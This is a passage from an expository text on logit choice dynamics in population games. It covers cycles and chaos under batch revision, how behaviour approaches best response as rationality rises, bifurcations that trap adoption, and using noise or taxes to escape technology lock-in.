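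A more rational population is easier to destabilise. If β is below about 4.4, the app's rest point is stable even when everyone revises together. At β = 100, a batch of 12% is enough to make it unstable. A large β makes people react strongly to small differences in travel time. This helps when others can respond to each change, but hurts when they all react to the same outdated figure. With network benefits, the next share always increases with the current one, so no batch size causes cycles.

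Batches can also produce chaos. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) shows that in two-option games with crowding, the population's path can be chaotic in the sense Li and Yorke defined in 1975, given a suitable revision rule and length of period. This means that infinitely many starting points have paths that repeatedly come close together and separate again. Li and Yorke proved that this happens whenever a continuous rule for one variable has a cycle of three steps.

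The navigation app has such a cycle if β = 100 and half the population revises each period. The share goes from 43% to 72% to 86% and back to 43%. The app therefore meets Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. Yet a population that starts with no users soon settles into the three-step cycle, so adoption can be chaotic in this sense and still look predictable.

The path of adoption also depends on how much weight people give to past outcomes. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) models a crowd that repeatedly chooses between two congested resources, such as two roads, and learns from past outcomes. If people never discount old outcomes and the equilibrium is not an even split, a sufficiently strong response to payoffs almost always leads to chaos. If they discount old outcomes enough, the crowd alternates between two states. The logit rule used here depends only on current payoffs.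 When everyone revises together under crowding, a higher share in one period always means a lower share in the next and a higher one in the period after that. The shares in every second period therefore move in one direction, so alternation between two shares is the most complicated outcome possible.

There is some experimental evidence on simultaneous choices, but it is hard to interpret. *A class of evolutionary models for participation games with negative feedback* (Dindo and Tuinstra, 2010) reports an experiment with six groups of seven people. In each of 50 rounds, everyone decided at the same time whether to take part in a project. Staying out paid 100. Taking part paid 125 on average if no more than four people in the group did so, and 75 if more did. Participation fluctuated around an average of 57% until the end.

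The fluctuations in participation resemble overshooting, and about 73% of individual switches came straight after a round in which the other choice had paid more. But participation would also fluctuate if seven people each took part independently with the equilibrium probability of 58%. Its standard deviation would then be 0.187, compared with 0.169 in the experiment. Dindo and Tuinstra point out that individuals did not behave like independent randomisers, since they switched 14 times on average instead of the expected 24. This casts doubt on randomisation as the explanation, but the size of the fluctuations does not support overshooting either. A group of several hundred would be a better test, because the fluctuations from independent randomisation would almost cancel out.

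### A third option

With three options, it takes two numbers to describe the population, so a path can loop without passing through the same state in opposite directions. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. If the game has a potential, Π still rises along every path, so cycles are impossible. Sandholm shows that a potential exists when drivers choose among any number of routes. One more driver on route A delays those on route B by exactly as much as one more driver on B delays those on A, because both delays arise on the roads that the two routes share.

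Rock-paper-scissors lacks this symmetry. More people playing rock is bad for scissors, but more people playing scissors is good for rock. Suppose that a tie pays 0, a win pays w and a loss costs l, and that everyone faces the average result against the whole population. The rest point is an even split. A calculation like the one for the local rate shows that small departures from it spiral, and that they grow at the rate

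β(l − w)/6 − 1.

If wins and losses are equally large, the first term vanishes and the population returns to the even split at every β. If a loss costs 2 and a win pays 1, the rate is β/6 − 1, so the even split is unstable once β exceeds 6. A population with a lot of rock then moves towards paper, but because people reconsider only occasionally, it keeps moving there after scissors has become the better choice. At a low β, people respond too weakly to sustain the cycling. Just above β = 6, one cycle takes about 1.2 units of time.

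In the same game, the exact best-response dynamic also cycles forever, around a triangle, while noisier populations settle down, so noise does not cause these cycles. Hommes and Ochea (2012) show in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* that stable cycles of this kind arise in three-option games under the logit dynamic as β changes, although the replicator dynamic doesn't produce them there. In their earlier working paper, *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010), they find chaos even in continuous time, with four options and a weighted version of the logit dynamic.

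Raising the rationality parameter β can end cycling as well as start it. Cianfanelli and Como simulate a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1, and each option pays 2 against itself, much like a network benefit. At β = 1, the population settles at an even split. At β = 2, it cycles. At β = 5, it settles again, with nearly everyone choosing the same option, and the starting point determines which one. The network benefit is now strong enough to keep people from switching to the option that beats theirs.

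Cycles can also occur with only two options if the environment changes in response to what people choose. Paarporn studies such a case in *The madness of people* (2023). The condition of the environment is then a second variable, so the argument that ruled out cycles no longer applies. In one numerical example, the population and its environment cycle together when β is between about 5.7 and 7.8, and settle down outside that range. For a technology, the second variable might be network quality, which degrades under heavy use and recovers under light use.

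Umezuki (2018), in *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics*, combines batch revision with a third option and finds that the population may either drift around a closed loop or jump between three states in turn. Both patterns can be stable with the same payoffs and β, in which case the starting point determines which one occurs.

People's choices cycle in laboratory games. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let groups play in continuous time. In one of their games, a tie paid 60 points, a win added 6 or 12, and a loss took away 30 or 60, so the theory predicts instability. The groups cycled, and the time average of the best-response cycle predicted average play better than the Nash equilibrium did where the two differed. But cycles also persisted in games that the theory classes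 as stable. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people move toward the currently better option with a delay more than it supports the theory's exact threshold between cycling and stability.

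## In what sense does behaviour approach best response as the parameter grows?

Best response is the limit of the logit rule as β grows, but a population could approach it in its individual choices, in the share at which it settles, or in its whole path over time. A β that is high enough for one of these may be too low for another. Suppose 35% of people use the digital wallet. At β = 12, individuals lose very little from their mistakes, yet the wallet spreads to almost everyone, whereas under exact best response it dies out.

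### Individual choices

A mistake means abstaining when the gain g is positive and adopting when g is negative. In both cases, the probability of a mistake is 1/(1 + exp(β|g|)). Dropping the 1 from the denominator shows that this probability is less than exp(−β|g|).

At an exact tie, half of the people who reconsider adopt, whatever β is. Cianfanelli and Como give the more general result that logit choices spread evenly over all the best options as the noise vanishes. Mistakes remain common close to a tie, with a probability above 10% whenever |g| is below ln 9/β, or about 2.2/β. For the wallet at β = 10, this covers every share from 18% to 62%. At β = 100 it covers only the shares from 37.8% to 42.2%, but at some shares in that range people choose wrongly almost half the time. Raising β narrows the range but never removes it, so no single β makes mistakes rare at every share.

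These frequent mistakes are cheap, however. A person's expected loss is the gain they forgo times the probability of forgoing it, |g|/(1 + exp(β|g|)). If we write u for β|g|, the loss becomes

(1/β) · u/(1 + exp(u)).

The second factor depends only on u. It is largest where exp(u)(u − 1) = 1, at u ≈ 1.28, where it equals 0.278. The expected loss from a choice therefore never exceeds about 0.28/β, whatever the gain. At β = 10 the worst case is a gain of 0.128, which a person misses 22% of the time, for an average loss of 0.028. Measured in payoffs, individual choices thus approach best response at every share at once as β grows. The bound covers only people's losses from their own choices, not the effects of those choices on others.

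### Where the population settles

At a logit equilibrium, the share who choose adoption equals the share who already use the technology, so the log-odds of x must equal βg(x). Dividing by β gives

g(x) = (1/β) ln(x/(1 − x)).

If the rest points approach some share as β grows, that share is a Nash equilibrium. If the share lies strictly between 0 and 1, its log-odds are finite, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the gain there must be zero. If the share is 1, the log-odds of the rest points are eventually positive, so the gain at x = 1 can't be negative and no adopter wants to stop. The argument for 0 is the same with the signs reversed.

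McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the error vanishes, and Cianfanelli and Como state the result for games between large populations. The result depends on errors vanishing. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives an example in which people in effect toss a coin half the time and follow the logit rule otherwise. They still choose better options more often, but at least a quarter of them pick the worse of two options at any β, so adoption of snow tyres would never exceed 75%.

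The limits need not include every Nash equilibrium. Imagine a wallet with no running cost, so that g = x. Universal abstention is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone adopter neither gains nor loses. But the gain is never negative, so at least half of the people who reconsider adopt, and every rest point is above 50%. As β grows, the only limit is full adoption. (Gavin and colleagues prove that with linear gains the rest points approach all the Nash equilibria, but they count an end point only if switching away from it would bring a loss.)

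Cianfanelli and Como show that a strict equilibrium can't disappear in this way. For every strict Nash equilibrium, there is a curve of stable logit equilibria that leads to it as β grows. With two options, we can prove this by looking near the equilibrium, such as full adoption of the wallet. At any share above 70%, the gain is at least 0.3, so at β = 10 fewer than 5% of the people who reconsider abstain. The share therefore rises if it is between 70% and 95% and falls if it is at 100%, so there is a rest point between 95% and 100%. Above 70%, the logit curve has a slope below 0.5, so it can cross the line p = x only once. This makes the rest point the only one above 70%, and the small slope also makes it stable. A higher β makes the curve even flatter in this range.

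The same steps work for any strict equilibrium because the gain varies continuously and so stays positive near the equilibrium. The proof for many options and several populations is similar. If nearly everyone plays the equilibrium and β is large, nearly everyone who reconsiders chooses it again. A fixed-point theorem then implies that there is a rest point nearby, which is stable because people respond only weakly to small changes.

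How close a rest point is to its limit depends on the kind of equilibrium. Near a strict equilibrium, the distance is just the probability of a mistake, which is roughly exp(−βc), where c is what a person would lose by switching. Near a mixed equilibrium, where people are indifferent, the distance shrinks much more slowly. Let x* be such an equilibrium. Close to it, the gain is approximately g′(x*)(x − x*), and the log-odds are approximately ln(x*/(1 − x*)). Putting both into the equation for the rest point gives

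x ≈ x* + ln(x*/(1 − x*))/(βg′(x*)).

For the navigation app, g′ = −1, so the rest point is approximately x* − ln(x*/(1 − x*))/β, or 0.8 − 1.386/β.

| β | Snow tyres | Wallet, highest rest point | Navigation app | App, by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.533 | 0.560 | −0.586 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9975 | 0.710 | 0.661 |
| 100 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.787 | 0.786 |
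| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The approximation is useless at β = 1, where it gives a negative share, but good at β = 100. Once β is large, multiplying it by ten divides the app's distance from equilibrium by about ten, while the distances for the tyres and the wallet become too small to matter. The same β can put one technology within a fraction of a percentage point of its Nash equilibrium and leave another nine points away.

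Exact best response doesn't explain why 80% of the people who reconsider would choose the app at its equilibrium, because they are indifferent there. Under the logit rule, the share settles slightly below 80%, where the app is still better by about 1.386/β. As β grows, this advantage shrinks, but people become proportionally more sensitive to it. The product of β and the advantage therefore stays near 1.386, or ln 4, the value at which the odds of adopting are four to one. An equilibrium at 50% would need no advantage, so the logit rest point would be exactly there at every β.

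Cianfanelli and Como also prove that in every game of this kind, if β is low enough, a single rest point attracts all paths. This point tends to an even split as β falls to zero. With crowding there is a single rest point at every β, as Hofbauer and Sandholm had shown for a broad class of games. Cianfanelli and Como extend this to drivers who differ in how they value delay and tolls, on networks made of sets of parallel roads joined end to end. The wallet example has two strict equilibria, so it must go from one rest point to several as β rises. This happens at about β = 6.9.

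### The path over time

When the wallet again starts at 35%, adopting loses 0.05, so under exact best response nobody adopts it and the share falls as 0.35e^(−t). Under the logit rule, the fraction who adopt at this share is 1/(1 + exp(0.05β)), which equals 35% at β = ln(0.65/0.35)/0.05, or about 12.4. The share rises at first if β is below this value and falls if β is above it.

At β = 12, 35.4% of the people who reconsider choose the wallet, barely more than the 35% who already use it. Each new user makes the wallet more attractive, so the share reaches 90% after about 4.1 units of time and settles at 99.9%. At β = 13, 34.3% choose it, and the share falls to 0.6%. For any β between 5 and 12.4, adoption settles at 93% or more. For β below 5, the share also rises but settles closer to one half.

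The choices that lead the population in the opposite direction from best response are small mistakes. At the start, a person who adopts at β = 12 loses 0.05, and the expected loss per choice is about 0.018. Here the mistakes benefit everyone, because the final payoff is nearly 0.6 instead of nearly nothing. But if the running cost were 0.6 and the population started at 65% adoption, best response would lead to full adoption, and the logit path at β = 12 would lead to almost none. So the bound of 0.28/β on each person's expected loss places no comparable limit on what the population gains or loses.

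The β needed for the two kinds of path to agree depends on the starting share. It is 8.5 for a start at 30%, 45 at 39%, and 410 at 39.9%. For any start below 40%, a large enough β makes the paths agree, but no single β works for all of these starts.

Once β is past the threshold, the logit path soon comes close to the best-response path. From 35%, the logit share can only fall, which makes adopting less attractive. The fraction who adopt therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1/(1 + exp(0.05β)). These adopters are the only difference between the two paths, so the same limit applies to the gap between the paths, which is at most 7.6 percentage points at β = 50 and at most 0.7 at β = 100.

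The navigation app needs a different argument because its best-response path stops exactly at a tie. Let z be the gap between the best-response path and the logit path, and let m be the current probability of a mistake on the logit path. Both paths start from the same share, and as people reconsider, the gap grows at a rate of at most m − z, so it can grow only while z is below m. The gap is also never larger than the size of the gain on the logit path, because the app's gain changes one for one with the share and best response never takes the share past 80%. While the gap is growing, z² is therefore less than m times the size of the gain. This product is the expected loss from a choice, which is at most 0.28/β, so z never exceeds 0.53/√β.

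At β = 100 this guarantees a gap of at most 5.3 percentage points. If the app starts with no users, the actual gap peaks at 1.6 points, when the best-response path reaches 80%. At β = 10 the peak is 11 points.

### Starting from indifference

If the wallet starts at exactly 40%, there is no single best-response path to compare it with. Oyama (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems*, counts a path as a solution if, at almost every moment, some best response would produce its current rate of change. Many paths from 40% meet this condition.

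Only one logit path starts at 40%. Half of the people who reconsider there adopt, which is more than the 40% who already use the wallet, so the share rises. At β = 100, the path soon follows the best-response path that heads straight for full adoption, with a delay of about 0.05 units of time, and the delay shrinks as β grows. The critical mass at β = 100 is 39.6%. A population that starts there stays there, and one that starts at 39.5% declines. By choosing starting shares ever closer to 40% as β rises, we can obtain any of the best-response paths as a limit, including those that wait before leaving. Long waits require a starting share extremely close to the critical mass, because at β = 100 a small distance from it grows about ten-billion-fold per unit of time.

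The general theorem therefore compares the logit path with a set of best-response paths. *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) uses the following result, which holds for any fixed length of time and margin of error. If the perturbation of best response is small enough, every point that a perturbed path reaches in that time is within the margin of a point that some best-response path reaches, though the best-response path may need a slightly different starting point.

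Benaïm and colleagues call the logit rule a small perturbation of best response because they measure the distance between the two graphs rather than the difference at each share. At a share just below 40%, almost half the people choose adoption even though the best response is to abstain. But the best-response graph is a step whose vertical part, at 40%, contains every adoption probability from 0 to 1, and the steep part of the logit curve runs close to it. At β = 10, every point on the logit curve is within about 0.16 of the step, either horizontally or vertically, and at β = 100 every point is within 0.034.

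They also show that if a set of states attracts all nearby best-response paths, the logit dynamic has an attracting set close to it when β is large enough. For the wallet, these sets shrink to the two strict equilibria as β grows. But a logit rest point need not attract nearby paths. In one of their examples, with four options, every best-response path reaches the even split in finite time. The even split is also the only logit equilibrium, yet it is unstable at every large β. Linearising the equation, as for rock-paper-scissors, gives a growth rate of β/4 − 1 for small departures, so instability begins at β = 4. The population appears to circle the even split in a loop that tightens as β grows, so its state gets closer to the Nash equilibrium without settling there.

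### Following one rest point from β = 0

The rest point a population reaches over time depends on where it started. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a way to select one Nash equilibrium without choosing a starting share. Their method begins at β = 0, where the only rest point is an even split, and follows that rest point continuously as β rises. In almost every game, this leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium.

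For the navigation app, this branch runs from 0.5 through 0.56 and 0.71 towards 0.8. For the wallet, adopting is better by 0.1 at an even split, so the branch rises to full adoption. It can't cross back below 50%, because the log-odds are zero at an even split but the gain is not, so an even split can't be a rest point when β > 0. The wallet's lower rest points lie on a separate curve that doesn't reach back to β = 0. Where the branch ends therefore depends on which option is better when half the population has adopted, not on which equilibrium makes people better off. With a running cost of 0.6, it would end at zero adoption, even though each person would gain 0.4 if everyone used the wallet.

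Zhang proves the result for logit and for other smooth rules under which better options are more likely to be chosen and errors vanish as β grows. For almost all payoffs, the pairs of β and rest point form smooth curves that neither cross nor branch. The curve that starts at the even split can't return to β = 0, because there is no other rest point there, so it must continue to arbitrarily large β. The exceptions are games with an exact balance, such as a wallet with a running cost of 0.5, where the curve branches into three.

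If β rises all along the branch, one can read the branch as describing people who begin by choosing at random and learn to judge payoffs more accurately with experience. Zhang notes that estimates of β do usually rise over the course of an experiment. But the branch can turn back, and following it then requires β to fall for a while. Suppose a technology has a gain of 0.05 until 70% of people use it, and the gain then rises steadily to 1 at 80% adoption. On the branch, β climbs to 17 as the share goes from 50% to 70%, drops to 1.4 as the share reaches 80%, and then climbs again. A population whose β only rose would have to leave the branch when β reached 17 and jump to a much higher share.

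Gambit, a software package for game theory, still follows the branch to find Nash equilibria numerically. It stops when the maximum regret, the most that any player could gain by switching strategies, is a small enough fraction of the range of payoffs.

For the wallet, the branch leads to the equilibrium favoured by risk dominance, an older criterion by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. When everyone has the same payoffs, risk dominance favours the option that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, reported that the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two options. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that this can fail when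 the two sides have different payoffs.

Suppose, for example, that customers gain 11q − 1 from using the wallet if a share q of shops accept it, and that shops gain 20p − 18 from accepting it if a share p of customers use it. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each side would incur by switching alone. This product is 10 × 2 = 20 at full adoption and 1 × 18 = 18 at no adoption, so full adoption is risk-dominant. But if both sides have the same β, the branch leads to no adoption. At β = 0.1, 57% of customers use the wallet and 34% of shops accept it. At β = 0.5, only 39% of customers use it and fewer than 1% of shops accept it. The shops have more at stake, so they respond sharply at a β where customers still choose almost at random, and most shops have refused the wallet before the customers' preference for it has much effect.

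## Why can a small change in the parameter overturn the outcome?

Suppose that nobody uses the digital wallet yet. Its share eventually reaches 98% at β = 6.8, but only 14% at β = 7. Individuals behave almost identically at both values. When there are no users, 6.2% of the people who reconsider adopt at β = 6.8, and 5.7% at β = 7. The outcome changes because two new rest points appear as β rises from 6.8 to 7, and the growing share settles at the lower one.

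### One crossing or three

We can see this by plotting the adoption probability p(x) against the share x, together with the 45-degree line p = x. The share rises where the curve lies above the line, because more people choose the wallet than currently use it, and falls where the curve lies below. Every crossing is a rest point, which is stable if the curve passes from above the line to below it and a critical mass if the curve passes from below to above.

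| Share of users | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction adopting, β = 5 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 37.8% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Fraction adopting, β = 10 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 5, the fraction choosing to adopt exceeds the current share of users until that share reaches 94%, the only point where the two are equal. At β = 10, they are equal at three points. The fraction choosing to adopt exceeds the current share below 2.2%, falls short of it between 2.2% and 33%, and exceeds it again between 33% and 99.8%. A population that starts with no users therefore settles at 2.2%, and only one that starts above 33% reaches near-universal adoption.

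The curve crosses the line at least once because the logit rule never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the curve starts above the line at x = 0 and ends below it at x = 1. To cross again, it has to rise back above the line, which requires a slope greater than 1 somewhere. The slope βg′(x)p(1 − p) can't exceed 1 if β times the largest slope of g is at most 4, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The curve then crosses the line only once, and the population ends up at the same share wherever it starts.

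This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The wallet's gain has a slope of 1, so the condition guarantees a single rest point only up to β = 4, but there is still only one at β = 6.8. A steep curve crosses the line three times only if its steep part is close enough to the line. The wallet's curve is steepest at a share of 40%, where half of the people who reconsider choose to adopt, so at moderate β the steep part lies well above the line.

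With a linear gain, there are at most three crossings. At a rest point, the log-odds of x equal βg(x). For the wallet, the log-odds minus βg(x) has slope 1/(x(1 − x)) − β, which is zero at no more than two shares. This difference therefore changes direction at most twice and equals zero at most three times.

### Finding the critical β

As β rises from 5, the lower part of the curve sinks towards the line. The critical β is the value at which the two touch. At that point they have the same height and the same slope:

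βg(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and βg′(x)x(1 − x) = 1.

The second condition also says that the local rate r is zero, so a small gap between the share and the rest point no longer closes at an exponential rate. For g = x − c, where c is the running cost, the conditions become

β = 1/(x(1 − x)) and c = x − x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The easiest way to find the critical β is to choose a share x and calculate the cost and the β for which the curve touches the line there. As x goes from 0 to 1, the cost rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each cost between 0 and 1 has exactly one critical β.

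| Running cost c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical β | 48.6 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Share where the curve touches the line | 2.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 17.6% | 24.0% | 50% |

Costs above 0.5 mirror those below it. The critical β for c = 0.6 is the same as for c = 0.4, but the curve touches the line at 82.4% instead of 17.6%.

At c = 0.5, the two options are equally good when half the population has adopted, so an even split is a rest point at every β. It is stable up to β = 4. Above that value it becomes a critical mass, and two stable rest points move away from it, one on each side. They move quickly at first, reaching 37% and 63% at β = 4.1, and 14% and 86% at β = 5. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the branches plotted against β. The outcome changes continuously, since a population that starts with no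 users settles just below 50% when β is just above 4.

At c = 0.4, two new rest points appear together at 17.6%, where the curve touches the line, as β rises past 6.9. As β rises further, the stable one moves down and the other, the critical mass, moves up. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The high rest point still exists, but the outcome jumps because a population that starts with no users now stops at the new stable rest point, far below the high one.

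When β is just below its critical value, adoption still becomes widespread, but only after a long delay. At β = 6.8 and a share of 17.6%, the curve is only 0.3 percentage points above the line, so the share grows very slowly in this region. Starting from zero, the wallet takes about 38 units of time to reach 90%, and more than 27 of those are spent between 10% and 25%. At β = 5, it reaches 90% in 10.5 units. If people reconsider once a month, adoption at β = 6.8 looks stuck for over two years before it takes off. An observer who watched only the first year could not tell this population from one with β = 7, where adoption really is stuck.

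### Why sharper choice can trap a population

Adopting the wallet loses 0.4 when no one else uses it, so the first adopters are people who make a mistake, experiment, or have personal reasons. Later adopters benefit from them. At β = 5, enough people adopt early to make the wallet attractive to others. At β = 10, people more reliably avoid a choice that is currently bad for them, so too few adopt early to make the wallet attractive to others.

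If not using the wallet has a payoff of zero, the population's average payoff is x(x − 0.4). This is 0.50 at the rest point for β = 5 and slightly negative at the low rest point for β = 10. People in the β = 10 population choose more accurately but are worse off as a group. Counting the noise as a real benefit, as one should if it reflects personal tastes, raises the two averages to 0.55 and about 0.002, so the β = 5 population is still better off.

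At β = 10, the quantity Π, which never falls along a path of the logit dynamic, has a peak at 2.2% and then drops from 0.002 to −0.014 at the critical mass, so the population cannot cross. (In a finite population, chance can eventually carry it across.)

A high β is harmful here only because of where the population starts. From 35%, both populations reach high adoption, and the one with β = 10 gets closer to 100%. The best arrangement would be a low β while the technology spreads and a high β afterwards.

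Noise can also make most people abandon a technology that benefits everyone. Suppose the running cost is 0.6 and everyone already uses the wallet, so each person is 0.4 better off than without it. At β = 10, adoption stays at 97.8%. At β = 5, the few people who leave make the wallet less useful, more people follow, and adoption falls to 6.4%. Noise at this level doesn't bring about wide adoption in a population that starts with no users either, because adoption there also ends up at 6.4%.

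So with a linear gain, noise favours the risk-dominant option, whether or not that option is new or makes people better off.

Similar reversals occur in models where the environment responds to people's choices. *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (2026) combines logit choice with a disease that people can catch repeatedly. Under some conditions in its model, the disease-free state is unstable if people are highly rational but becomes stable once rationality falls below a threshold. A plausible reason is that precautions seem pointless when infection is rare, so highly rational people drop them, while people who choose more randomly keep taking some.

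*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds a related effect in individuals who learn from experience. Without exploration, an option's early advantage can stay in a person's preferences indefinitely. With exploration at rate η, old advantages fade over a time of about 1/η, and some equilibria disappear as η rises. Exploration thus weakens the effect of past experience on each learner, much as a low β weakens the effect of the starting share on a population.

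### Counting rest points in every two-option game

Gavin and colleagues solve the equation for the rest points with a special function. For the wallet, we can rearrange x = 1/(1 + exp(−β(x − c))) and write y = −βx and r = exp(−βc), which gives

y·exp(y) + ry = −βr.

The r-Lambert function W_r is defined as the solution y of an equation of this form, so the rest points are x = −W_r(−βr)/β. This formula is no easier to evaluate than the original equation, since one still has to compute W_r numerically. It is useful because mathematicians already know how many values W_r has.

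The left-hand side has slope (1 + y)exp(y) + r, which is smallest at y = −2, where it equals r − exp(−2). If r is at least exp(−2), the left-hand side never decreases, so the equation has only one solution. For the wallet this condition is βc ≤ 2, so there is a single rest point at least up to β = 5. At a higher β the left-hand side rises, falls and rises again. The equation then has three solutions only if −βr lies between the left-hand side's values at its two turning points, which happens once β exceeds 6.9.

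Gavin and colleagues carry this out for every game with two options and payoffs that are linear in the share:

| Gain from adopting | Number of rest points |
|---|---|
| Never negative (and not always zero) | One at every β |
| Never positive (and not always zero) | One at every β |
| Positive with no adopters, negative with full adoption | One at every β |
| Negative with no adopters, positive with full adoption | One below a critical β, three above it |

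In linear games, a population can get trapped only if full adoption and zero adoption are both strict equilibria. This isn't true when gains are curved. The technology whose gain rises from 0.05 to 1 between 70% and 80% adoption always benefits its users. But for any β between about 1.4 and 17, a population that starts at zero adoption stops at or below 70%, even though there is another stable rest point above 80%.

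The change from one rest point to three, which the paper describes as a pitchfork, is strictly one only when the gain is zero at an even split. Otherwise, the paper's own theorem gives two rest points at the critical β: the original one and a new one that splits into a pair as β increases. This second kind of change is a fold. Cianfanelli and Como plot both shapes for a game in which each option's payoff is proportional to the share of people using it. If the two options are equally valuable, the branches form a pitchfork at β = 2. If one is twice as valuable as the other, a separate pair of rest points appears at about β = 3.1.

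The type of bifurcation matters for policy. Near a pitchfork, a small change in β has a limited effect on the final share, and reversing the change undoes the effect. The same change can move the final share by 80 percentage points near a fold, and the population may not return to its earlier state when β does.

### Using noise to escape lock-in

Leonardos and colleagues base a policy on this irreversibility for a population locked in to an old, wasteful technology although a better one exists. The value of each technology is proportional to its share of users, and the old one also has a cost γ. Nobody wants to be the first to leave. They model the path with a noise-adjusted version of the replicator equation, but it has the same rest points as the logit dynamic, with the same stability.

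If γ = 0.2, the gain from choosing the new technology is 2(x − 0.4), twice the wallet's gain at every share. The wallet can therefore illustrate their mechanism with β = 2/T, where T is their temperature. The critical β of 6.9 corresponds to T = 0.29.

1. The population starts at β = 10 with 2.2% adoption. The planner gradually adds noise. At β = 7, adoption has risen to 13.7%, and the critical mass has come down from 33% to 21.5%.
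2. At β = 6.9, the low rest point and the critical mass meet at 17.6%.
3. Slightly below that value, both have vanished. The only remaining rest point is near 98%, so the old technology collapses.
4. The planner removes the noise. Adoption is now far above the critical mass, so it stays high and ends at 99.8% when β is back at 10.

β is the same at the beginning and at the end, but adoption has gone from 2.2% to 99.8%. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Adding noise again would not restore the old technology, because the high rest point has no critical mass to merge with. It would only slide towards 50% as β approached zero.

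The new technology is still a minority choice at the tipping point. In the example that Leonardos and colleagues plot, the old technology's share falls from 69% just before the collapse to 15% after it. The 69% share implies that γ is about 0.04, so the new technology's advantage is much smaller than in the wallet example. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that a greater cost advantage reduces the noise required to trigger the collapse, which agrees with the rise in the critical β as c falls.

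The planner doesn't need to wait at each noise level until the population settles, as in the theorem. Adoption only has to pass the critical mass that will exist once the noise is gone. If the planner lowers the wallet's β from 10 to 5 in one step, adoption passes 33% after about four units of time, and the planner can then stop the noise. If the planner stopped it after two units, adoption would fall back to 2.2%.

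The population recovers more slowly from disturbances near the tipping point, so it may be possible to tell when that point is close. A small gap between adoption and the low rest point halves in 0.9 units of time at β = 10, but takes four units to halve at β = 7.

Within the model, the mechanism still works if the payoffs differ from the assumed ones by less than both γ and 1 − γ, although the population may settle near the calculated rest points rather than exactly at them. Leonardos and colleagues also let the total value of a technology grow as its share raised to any power above 1, and a temperature of 1/2 is always high enough.

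The mechanism, however, works only if the new technology is risk-dominant, which the paper's assumptions guarantee. For a wallet with a running cost of 0.6, no amount of noise would move the population from zero to high adoption. If the wallet were already popular, the same policy would cause adoption to collapse.

### Does a tax act like noise?

A planner can't set β directly, so Leonardos and colleagues use their equal tax on all technologies to lower it. They apply this to cryptocurrency mining, where the old technology uses a lot of electricity. They suggest taxing all exchanges between cryptocurrencies and ordinary money, not just those involving wasteful cryptocurrencies.

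The first difficulty is that the mechanism starts at a temperature of zero, where people always choose the better option. A proportional tax has no effect on such a population, because the better option remains better after tax, however small the difference. The tax can only amplify existing noise. For the wallet, the tax must exceed 1 − 6.9/β, which is 31% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 100, and approaches 100% as the population becomes more rational.

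A temporary subsidy to adopters would instead lower the running cost, c. At β = 10, the low rest point disappears once c falls below 0.319, so a subsidy of a little over 0.08 per adopter is enough. At β = 100, the subsidy would have to be 0.34. Subsidies also work in the model, but Leonardos and colleagues prefer an equal tax because governments often find it hard to favour one technology openly.

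The tax acts like noise only if it also applies to losses. A lone wallet user loses 0.4, so under a 31% tax the government would have to refund 31% of that loss. If it taxes the benefit of the wallet but leaves users to pay the full running cost, the gain becomes (1 − τ)x − 0.4, where τ is the tax rate. Once τ exceeds 20%, adopting is worse than abstaining when half the population uses the wallet. Any noise then works against the wallet, and the tax would keep the population where it is instead of helping it switch.

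In the mining application, mistakenly taxing rewards without deducting electricity bills would make the transition easier. The old technology has higher costs, so the tax would reduce its profits by a larger proportion. Part of the effect would therefore come from the tax favouring the new technology after all.

Even a tax with full refunds works only if the noise doesn't shrink with the payoffs. The noise would shrink if people misjudged payoffs by a fixed percentage, but not if it came from the effort that attention takes or from personal reasons unrelated to money. The proposal therefore depends on an empirical claim about the source of the noise, and Leonardos and colleagues list laboratory and field tests as future work.

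### When people want to conform

The economists Brock and Durlauf find the same threshold in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, which studies people who choose between two options and care about what others in their group choose. Once social interactions exceed the threshold, several levels of average behaviour are self-consistent, meaning that if people expect one of these levels, their choices produce it.

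Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, write the condition as

m = tanh(β(h + Jm)),

where the options are −1 and +1, m is the average choice, h is the private preference for +1, and J is the strength of the wish to conform. Physicists know this equation as the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

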